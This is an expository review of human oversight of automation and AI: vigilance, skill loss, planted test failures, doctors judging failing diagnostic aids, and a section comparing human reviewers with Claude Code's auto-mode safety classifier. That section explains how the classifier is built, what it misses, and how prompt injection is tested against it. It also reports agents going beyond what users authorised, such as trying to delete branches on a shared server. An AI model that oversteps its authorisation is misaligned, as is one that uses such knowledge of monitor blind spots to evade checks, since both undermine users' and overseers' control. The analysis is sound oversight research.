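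Bainbridge had described the same loss in industrial plants. Operators who ran a process by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automatic controls doesn't get that time, and must at first act on very little information.

### Loss of skill

Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the timing and size of control movements. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new output level, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing back and forth. After years of only monitoring, a formerly skilled operator may also overshoot, and then be unable to tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own corrections. Operators also forget the knowledge they need to diagnose faults if they don't use it. Bainbridge added that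 the first operators of automated plants had learned by controlling the process manually, which their successors would never do.

In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even though they said they rarely practised it, but they had more trouble with mental tasks that the automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Pilots most need these skills when automation fails without warning.

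The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They compared colonoscopies done without AI after its introduction with those from the three months before. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

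The comparison is observational, so something other than loss of skill may have caused the fall. Different patients had colonoscopies in the two periods. The centres also performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the three months after AI was introduced, counting those with AI, compared with 795 before, so doctors may have been busier or more tired. In the later period they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients even with AI, below the earlier rate without it. If doctors had only lost skill at working unaided, the AI would probably have made up for it. Either the AI helped little at these centres, or something else had changed, such as the patients.

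Three months is also a short time for doctors with that much experience to lose a skill. They may instead have been paying less attention because they were used to the software pointing things out, which would be closer to complacency. Doctors could probably recover from inattention quickly, but they would need retraining to regain a lost skill. The study does not show which explanation is correct, and it did not measure whether anyone missed a cancer.

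### Planted failures

If people miss failures because they rarely see them, organisations can plant fake ones. Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fake image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and tells screeners who report it that it was a test. Airports use it mainly to train screeners and measure their performance. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, but the airports may have differed in other ways, and most performance data are secret.

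Their own experiments test this more cleanly. In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. A control block had 250 displays, 10% of them with a T. Planting 50 extra targets, each followed by feedback, raised that share to 25%, and the students then detected more of the unplanted targets. In the eye-tracking experiment, planting raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%. In a further experiment, planted targets helped even without feedback, mainly by making targets seem more common, although people who received feedback did better overall.

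The benefit did not carry over to targets that nobody had planted. When the students searched for both Ts and Os but only one of the two letters was ever planted, they became no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that this was because they looked first at items that resembled the letter planted most often. An organisation can plant only failures it already knows about, so planting would help least with the failures for which it most needs a person. Becker and colleagues suggest that a varied set of planted weapons might help people find weapons in general, but this needs testing.

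Planting targets may also increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study by Wolfe and others that tried seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised the false alarm rate. Becker and colleagues found no such increase, but false alarms in their experiments were so rare that the researchers could not calculate sensitivity in the usual way, and a small increase would have been hard to see. In Fleck and Mitroff's data, detection improved from 69% to 81% while false alarms rose by only 0.16 percentage points.

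Raising the apparent prevalence of failures from 1% to 10% requires adding 1,000 planted failures to 10,000 real cases, which means 10% more cases to review. If the observer with a d′ of 2 adjusts to the new rate, they catch 46 real failures instead of 10 but raise 177 false alarms instead of 5. A second reader may be a better use of the time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

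Becker and colleagues list studies in which observers kept missing rare targets even when software showed them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at, or made them wait before answering. A key that lets people correct an answer is very easy to add, and would be worth including wherever people answer quickly and an action can be reversed.

### Rotation

Mackworth found that shorter watches and breaks maintained detection. If a fresh watcher had replaced each watcher in his experiment after half an hour, the average miss rate would have been about 16% instead of 24%. Rotating observers might also help with complacency, which appeared only after about 20 minutes in a study by Parasuraman and colleagues. It should help much less with misses caused by rarity, because a fresh observer who expects one failure in 100 cases also has good reason to set a strict criterion for reporting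 one.

Changing the watcher every half-hour also has a drawback that did not arise in Mackworth's clock test, where a new watcher could understand the pointer at a glance. In a plant where the operator needs 15 to 30 minutes to learn what the process is doing, the person on duty would hardly ever have a full picture. Overlapping shifts would avoid this but would need more staff.

### Variable reliability

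The complacency experiment also suggests making automation less consistent so that people keep checking it. At the average detection rates from the 2010 review, software that alternated between catching 87.5% and 56.25% of faults would catch about 72% on average, and its operators would raise the total to 95%. Software that always caught 87.5% would catch more on its own, but its complacent operators would raise the total to only 92%.

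The alternating software would lose its advantage if the constant software caught more than about 92% of faults and operators still caught 33% of the rest. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that complacency could still limit performance when such reliable software fails completely, but they did not test software that good. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Planted failures avoid part of this problem if the operator learns immediately that each one was a test.

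### Periodic manual work

Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. This has some experimental support. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy used a similar flight simulation in which people had been detecting few automation failures. They had some participants control the gauges by hand for 10 minutes before the software took over again. These participants then detected significantly more failures than people whose gauges had stayed automated.

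In an experiment reported by Parasuraman and colleagues, people alternated between 10-minute blocks of manual control and 10-minute blocks with one task automated. After each return to manual control, they performed no worse than a group that had never used automation. This is reassuring about frequent switching, but 10 minutes of automation is too short to reveal the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge.

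Working by hand can also do harm if the automation is better at the task. If AI helps a doctor find adenomas, every practice colonoscopy without it puts a real patient at some extra risk. Practising on a simulator avoids this. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, although fast and accurate reactions need a realistic one. Neither kind can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so she recommended teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses. Operators need more of this training as automation improves, because they deal with fewer alarms and so get less practice on the job.

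## How well people detect a failing AI adviser

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text current to 27 July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", override any output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation over contrary evidence. Article 72 also requires providers to keep collecting and analysing data on a system's performance after it goes on sale.

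The main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum detection rate, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. Article 14 also combines two different tasks, overriding an output (correcting one wrong answer) and detecting a dysfunction (noticing that the system as a whole has changed). A doctor might correct several wrong diagnoses without realising that the AI has started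 to make more of them, or realise that the AI is faulty without knowing which diagnoses are wrong.

### A failing diagnostic aid

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors and 11 experienced doctors, although the researchers describe them all as physicians. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with two pictures of each sound on the screen and a recommendation from an AI system.

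The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. But they had edited its recommendations so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half had to answer first, and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. Psychologists call this second procedure cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about a case before they receive advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on AI, although people liked it less than other designs.

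Participants' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block of ten recordings to 58% in the last. In the first block, they would have done better by copying the AI. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people did before seeing its advice. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants rejected the advice on 58% of those recordings and accepted it on the other 42%.

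They were even worse at noticing that the system had changed. Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) volunteered that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 (37.5%) reported it when asked directly about changes. The second figure may overstate how many noticed. No group used an AI with steady accuracy, so the experiment didn't measure how many people would have reported a decline that hadn't happened.

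Cognitive forcing, which made participants judge for themselves before seeing the advice, did not help. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that forcing would improve accuracy. With 24 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval calculated from the reported standard deviations runs from about 27 points worse with forcing to 2 points better. This is good evidence against a large benefit in that block, but weaker evidence of harm.

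The last block is also hard to interpret because it differed from the others in three ways. The AI was always wrong, the block always came last, and the researchers paired each sound with pictures from a different recording. They meant this mismatch as an extra clue that something had broken, but it could also have confused people. Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate its effect from the effect of the AI's errors.

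Participants in the cognitive forcing group gave a first answer before seeing the AI's advice on each case. The accuracy of these first answers did not change significantly from block to block, as expected when participants had not yet seen the advice and the researchers had chosen recordings of similar difficulty for each block. Participants gave their first answers just as late in the session as their final ones, and with the same mismatched sounds and pictures, so tiredness and the mismatch alone don't explain the fall in final accuracy. Participants lost accuracy when they saw wrong advice and abandoned correct answers, though the mismatch may have made them readier to do so.

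Participants' confidence in their first answers fell even though their accuracy did not. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that people who had heard that the AI was 96% accurate doubted themselves instead of the AI. They add that confidence fell sooner than trust in the AI, but this finding is tentative because it depends on which pairs of blocks differed significantly. Between the first block and the last, confidence after seeing the advice fell by 0.35 on a five-point scale and trust fell by 0.37.

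### Disagreement as a warning sign

The participants received no correct answers to compare with the AI's, so their main evidence about it was how often it disagreed with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, proposed that people in this position judge a model by how often it agrees with answers they feel sure of. How well this works depends on how good those answers are. Suppose a person is right with probability a and the AI with probability r, their errors are independent, and each case has two possible answers. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

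agreement rate = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r).

| AI's accuracy | Agreement, person right 75% of the time | Agreement, person right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 86% |
| 60% | 55% | 59% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0% | 25% | 5% |

When the AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, the less accurate person agrees with it on an average of 5.5 cases in ten, down from 7. That difference is about one standard deviation, so it could easily be chance. The last drop is much easier to notice, because the person and the AI now agree on only two or three cases in ten. But disagreement doesn't show who is wrong, and someone who believes the AI is 96% accurate may reasonably blame themselves at first.

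Real drift is usually smaller. When the invented classifier's error rate rises from 4.36% to 5.08%, checkers who always know the correct answer need about 7,200 cases before the excess reaches three standard deviations. If the classifier gives one of two answers and the checkers are right only 75% of the time, they need about 137,000 cases, which takes nearly two years at 200 cases a day. Even an attentive doctor could not be expected to notice such a change alone. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect malfunctions because they can use monitoring tools to track changes across many patients.

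### Reliance on advice about unfamiliar cases

An AI can also become less reliable when it is used on people unlike those in its training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, expected people to help in such cases, because they might notice that a pattern the AI had learned no longer applied. They used three prediction tasks, each with 1,296 online workers. One task was to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, and another was to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. For these two tasks, the AI was trained only on older defendants, and those younger than 25 or 26 served as the unfamiliar cases. In the third task, the AI was trained to identify people's professions from long biographies and was then given short ones.

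The table shows accuracy for the AI alone and for people who had no help from it.

| Task | Familiar: people | Familiar: AI | Unfamiliar: people | Unfamiliar: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, people with the AI's help did worse than the AI alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases the gap was smaller, but people still did not significantly outperform the AI in any task. In the two tasks about defendants, the gap narrowed because the AI got worse. People's own accuracy also fell by about five points, which suggests that young defendants are harder to predict.

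People agreed with the AI's wrong predictions significantly less often for unfamiliar defendants in every version of the release task, including one that never showed them the predictions. Participants in that version could not have detected the AI's mistakes, so their own judgements must have coincided with its errors less often. The drop in agreement is therefore not evidence that people can spot bad advice, although Liu and colleagues take it as a sign that people recognise the AI's mistakes better on such cases. It is still useful because it means that people and the AI were wrong about different defendants.

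With the biographies, people were generally no less likely to agree with wrong predictions when the cases were unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues suggest that the short texts left people less sure of their own answers, so they relied on the AI. Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin similarly found in a 2021 experiment that people relied on a model more for out-of-distribution cases than for familiar ones. Making people aware that the model might do worse on different data reduced this overreliance, but letting them visualise the data and the model's performance did not seem to help. People may therefore feel least able to check the AI on unfamiliar cases, where they have most reason to check it.

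Explanations were no more successful. Liu and colleagues let some participants change a defendant's details and see how the AI's prediction changed. In the two tasks about defendants, participants found this more useful than fixed explanations, but it did not make them more accurate or better at rejecting wrong predictions.

### When joint decisions beat either party

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

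The outcome depended heavily on whether the person or the AI performed better alone. When the AI was better, involving a person reduced performance compared with the AI alone (g = −0.54), but when people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and others that used the same design for different tasks. People sorted images of birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, while people with the AI's advice reached 90%. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached only 69%.

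If people's errors and the AI's were independent, both would be wrong on about 5% of the bird images and 12% of the reviews. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score about 95% on the birds and 88% on the reviews. People came close to this limit with the birds but fell far short with the reviews. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) calls the skill of knowing which to believe "appropriate reliance", which means following the AI where it is at least as capable as the person and ignoring it elsewhere. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

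Human oversight can fail even when an AI's accuracy falls below the person's, which is when oversight might seem most useful. From the second block of the heart-sound experiment onwards, participants were more accurate than the AI before seeing its advice, yet the advice still made them worse. One likely reason is that they had no way to learn that the AI had become less accurate than they were. Another is that an adviser with 50% accuracy gives no useful information when there are two equally common answers, so listening to it can only do harm unless it prompts them to reconsider.

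Some researchers think the average result underestimates people. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers had been correct. Only ten papers included feedback. People and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone when there was feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly worse when there was none (g = −0.17), but both estimates were compatible with zero.

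The difference was clearer when the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, g was −0.31, and with both it was 0.30, although only 24 of the 370 measured effects came from such conditions. No study varied only the feedback, so other differences between the experiments may have caused the result. Many deployed systems could not offer such feedback, because correct answers arrive months later or not at all.

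### Doctors who saw the outcomes

Immediate feedback doesn't guarantee that people will discover an AI's mistake. In the first experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 doctors treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless because, in both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

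On average, participants treated 89% of the patients the AI had labelled "high" and 56% of those it had labelled "low". Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct answer for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. Their average rating was 51 for the "low" group, which was almost exactly right, and 69.5 for the "high" group, which was almost 20 points too high.

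The doctors' treatment decisions may explain this. A doctor who treats 89% of 30 patients leaves only about three untreated, and there is roughly an even chance that none of the three will recover. If none do, the drug will seem to have raised the recovery rate from zero to 70%. In the "low" group, the same doctor would leave about 13 patients untreated, which gives a much better comparison. By following the labels, the doctors failed to collect the evidence that would have shown the labels were wrong. Neither their ratings of the AI's reliability nor their general attitudes to AI significantly affected how often they gave the drug.

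In a second experiment, patients recovered equally often with and without the drug. The doctors again generally trusted the labels and did not realise that the drug had no effect. According to DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026), the results closely resembled those of an earlier study with members of the public, so medical training seems to have offered little protection.

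Vinas and colleagues deliberately left out patients' histories, other illnesses and responses to earlier treatment, all of which a real doctor would know. The label was therefore the only reason to treat one patient differently from another. Their results show how poorly people learn from outcomes when a label also influences which outcomes they see, but not how doctors would respond to a label that contradicted a patient's symptoms.

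### Warnings and second opinions

A simple remedy is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such warnings reduced the bias 175 university students picked up from an AI while classifying fictitious tissue samples. A general warning can make people more cautious, but it doesn't help them decide which answer to distrust.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a more specific kind of help in a randomised trial. They gave 72 doctors trained in AI six written cases, with optional recommendations from the language model ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a traffic light for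 each recommendation. Each score was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

Reviewers who didn't know each doctor's group marked the doctors' reasoning. Doctors given the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The extra information combined a general statement about accuracy with a warning about the particular case, so we can't tell from the trial which of them helped.

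Because the traffic light is an automated monitor, the trial is evidence that people can make good use of a monitor's warning, but not that they can find errors without one. The light's value in practice would depend on how often the three models gave a green light to bad advice. People who had come to rely on the light might check a green recommendation less carefully than one with no light.

### What people can contribute

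The best argument for human overseers is that they may have information the AI lacks. A nurse who knows that the hospital replaced its scanner on Monday has a reason to distrust Tuesday's results, even if no single image looks wrong. Such knowledge is especially useful for noticing that a whole system has changed. A doctor can also examine the patient, ask a question or order another test.

Most of the experiments above removed this advantage. Participants in the heart-sound study knew only a patient's age group and sex and where on the body the recording came from. In the tasks about defendants, people saw the same seven facts as the AI. The results may therefore underestimate what people can do at work. On the other hand, Schlicker and colleagues note that their participants worked in a quiet room, while real doctors are often tired, interrupted and short of time.

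People have also been better than machines at recognising distorted images, though much of this advantage has gone. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared people with three well-known image networks on 12 kinds of distortion, and people did better on nearly all of them. Networks trained on one kind of distortion beat people on that kind but often did very badly on others, even similar-looking ones. If unfamiliar visual noise stops a network from recognising a pedestrian, a person who still can is a valuable check on it.

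Three years later, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer networks and 17 sets of unusual images. The best networks did better than people on most sets. The people saw each image for only a fifth of a second, so they might have done better with more time. But someone glancing at a moving camera feed often has little time too. Engineers can no longer assume that a person will recognise distorted images better than a good network.

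The 2021 comparison also offers other evidence in people's favour. Even when networks matched people's overall accuracy, the two got different images wrong, while most networks made similar mistakes to one another. In 2023 Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Geirhos found that classifiers built from image-generating models made more human-like errors than earlier networks did, so this difference may also be shrinking.

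A checker that makes different mistakes from a classifier can catch more of its errors than a more accurate checker that makes many of the same ones. Suppose the invented classifier gives one of two answers, and a second network with the same error rate shares half of its mistakes. The second network would miss 218 of the classifier's 436 daily errors because it would give the same wrong answers. A person who was wrong on 10% of cases, more than twice as often, but whose errors were unrelated to the classifier's, would miss only about 44. The person would also dispute about 956 correct answers, compared with 218 for the network, and would have to examine all 10,000 cases. The person may still be the better check where a miss would be very harmful and there are few cases.

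This advantage depends on people judging independently, and seeing the AI's answer can destroy it. In the heart-sound experiment, people's first answers stayed about as accurate when the AI failed, but many people then changed correct answers to match the AI's. The AI Act partly addresses this problem for systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. However, both are checking a match that the system has already proposed.

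An organisation could preserve independent judgements by recording people's first answers and having software compare them with the AI's. In the heart-sound experiment, 24 participants each gave first answers to ten recordings per block, making 240 answers per block. If they were right 75% of the time and their errors were independent of the AI's, they would have disagreed with it about 72 times in the first block and 108 times in the second. Across the whole group, that increase is about five standard deviations, though no single participant could be confident it was real. Somebody would still have to find out whether the doctors or the AI had got worse, for example by ordering further tests on some of the disputed cases. Collecting first answers also takes time, although Schlicker and colleagues suggest that this could help doctors keep their diagnostic skills.

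## Human and automated monitors compared on the same failures

The experiments with AI advisers measured how well people caught a machine's mistakes, but did not test an automated monitor on the same mistakes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has made that comparison with Claude Code, its coding agent. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead, and blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at systems that aren't the user's.

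### Dangerous commands among permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew the study would evaluate them but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

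Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows from these figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both the person and the classifier approved it, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier detected alone.

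This is mainly because the testers caught so few of the commands. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, the share of commands that both missed would have been the product of the two miss rates, 0.864 × 0.110 = 9.5%, or about 100 commands. The testers would then have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, adding only 1.5 percentage points to the share the classifier caught alone.

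The testers and the classifier also tended to miss the same commands. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, so 110 got past both, compared with the 100 expected if their misses were unrelated. Some commands probably looked harmless to both. If the 1,053 trials were independent, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. But Anthropic does not state how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, one harmless-looking command could explain much of the gap.

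Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not fall. Research on vigilance and rare events would predict the testers' decline. But each tester encountered only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved fastest.

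*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people over time through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to software projects. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. Fewer comments suggest less careful reading, but the higher approval rate does not necessarily mean more missed errors, since reviewers may have learned to give the agents better instructions.

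### Limits of the experiment

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default for many customers. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so their own files were not at risk. People might read prompts more carefully on their own projects, although Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of prompts in real use.

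Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers, so their low detection rate might reflect reluctance to block commands rather than low sensitivity. Signal detection theory can be used to check this roughly. The classifier detected 89% of harmful commands and, in an earlier test on other commands, blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.9. Testers who caught only 13.6% could be equally sensitive only if they blocked about three harmless commands in ten million. The calculation combines two different sets of commands, but that rate is so low that reluctance is very unlikely to fully explain the testers' low detection rate.

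Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety software had flagged. A language model graded the harm in these sessions. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their mode, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of work they did in each.

Anthropic designed the classifier to stop destructive commands, so planting one tested it well within the conditions it was built for. When conditions shift, an agent may instead take many slightly unsuitable actions, none of which looks dangerous alone. The experiment doesn't show whether people or the classifier would be better at noticing this pattern.

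### How the classifier works and what it misses

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains the design. Some actions that Anthropic considers low-risk, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. For the others, a language model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is told to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons through the case step by step before deciding again.

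The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to allow something dangerous. It removes the results because a file or web page may contain instructions planted by an attacker. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks relevant facts. For example, if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

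When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user. A false alarm therefore usually leads the agent to make one more attempt, without interrupting the user.

On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the quick check alone had a false alarm rate of 8.5%, and the second look reduced this to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, the second look raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%, though with so few cases the true rate after the second look could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second look lets through about one more dangerous action in every 10,000 actions but prevents about 810 false alarms. That is worthwhile unless a miss does more than roughly 800 times as much harm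 as a false alarm.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded what was permitted (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%). More than a third of all the actions tested were of kinds that auto mode allows without consulting its classifier. Of the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70% of those it should have blocked and blocked 32% of those it should have allowed.

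| Test cases | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to leak data (March 2026) | 5.7% |
| Planted dangerous commands (August 2026) | 11% |
| Real actions beyond what the user authorised (March 2026) | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests (April 2026) | 81% |

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between 17% and 81% to the kind of work tested. Anthropic also strengthened the classifier before August, so the rows don't all describe the same version. An average of the four would be meaningless, and a company choosing a monitor would need to know which test most resembles its own work.

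The test cases matter just as much when measuring resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. But attacks on its latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with the permission checks switched off, so the test provides little evidence of what the classifier adds. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, accepts in his commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he wants more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection.

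### Speed, coverage and outside knowledge

An automated check is quick enough to run at almost every step while an agent works for hours, and the computation costs far less than paying a person to wait for prompts. The classifier also doesn't tire, but because it is consistent, it can make the same mistake for every user who words a request the same way. A thousand people reviewing a thousand agents would make more mistakes in total, but they would be less likely to make the same one on the same day.

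Auto mode does not check some kinds of action, and many people switch off their own checks. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission prompts disabled. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, actions had gone ahead under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge what the command would do.

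People's main advantage is that they know what they want. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user knows whether they meant that. The experiment with planted commands gave testers little chance to use this knowledge, because the commands were clearly dangerous whatever the tester wanted. The experiment may therefore underestimate how many of the classifier's misses an attentive user would catch. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

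### Review of plans and single commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single commands. This may be because plans are easier to judge. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, while a prompt for a single command may show a line of code whose effects depend on a file the user hasn't read. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that the most common prompts, which show one raw command, give the user the least information.

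The two percentages don't measure how well people detect danger. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design, and most single commands may deserve approval. A fair test would hide the same dangerous step in a plan for some people and in a series of single commands for others.

Reviewing plans reduces the number of decisions, which should help if people stop reading after dozens of prompts. Software developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource, and compares monitors that refer five and 500 actions a day to a person. Its results come from modelling, not from observing reviewers, but they are consistent with the testers' decline after 50 prompts.

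A person who approves a plan approves only the steps it lists. In one case from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A short plan might have repeated the phrase "clean up old branches", and the user could have approved it without realising that it included branches on the server. One sensible division of work is for the user to approve the plan and any irreversible step, while software checks every other action against the plan.

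### When a second monitor helps

Engineers have studied combined monitors since long before language models. In general, the probability that two monitors both miss a failure is

m₁ × m₂ + covariance,

where m₁ and m₂ are their separate miss rates. The covariance is positive if the failures that are hard for one monitor tend to be hard for the other. For the planted commands, the formula gives 9.5% + 0.9% = 10.4%, or 110 of 1,053.

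Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treated an alarm and its human operator as two noisy and partly correlated sources of evidence. Suppose each gives every case a score for how wrong it looks, with a d′ of 2, and somebody averages the two scores. If r is the correlation between the random errors in the scores, the average has a sensitivity of

d′ × √(2 / (1 + r)).

At a false alarm rate of 1%, either monitor alone catches 37% of failures. Together they catch 69% if the correlation between their errors (r) is 0, and 49% if it is 0.5. If r is 1, they still catch only 37%, so the second monitor adds nothing even though it is as accurate as the first.

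In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, Elvers and Elrif (1997) tested people who watched for faults with an alarm's help while also doing a tracking task. The person and alarm together became less sensitive to faults as their information overlapped more. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially when the overlap was large.

People also combine evidence less well than the formula assumes. In 2017 Megan Bartlett and Jason McCarley gave participants an aid that was right 93% of the time and compared their performance with several mathematical models of joint decisions. The participants' performance matched that of some of the least efficient models.

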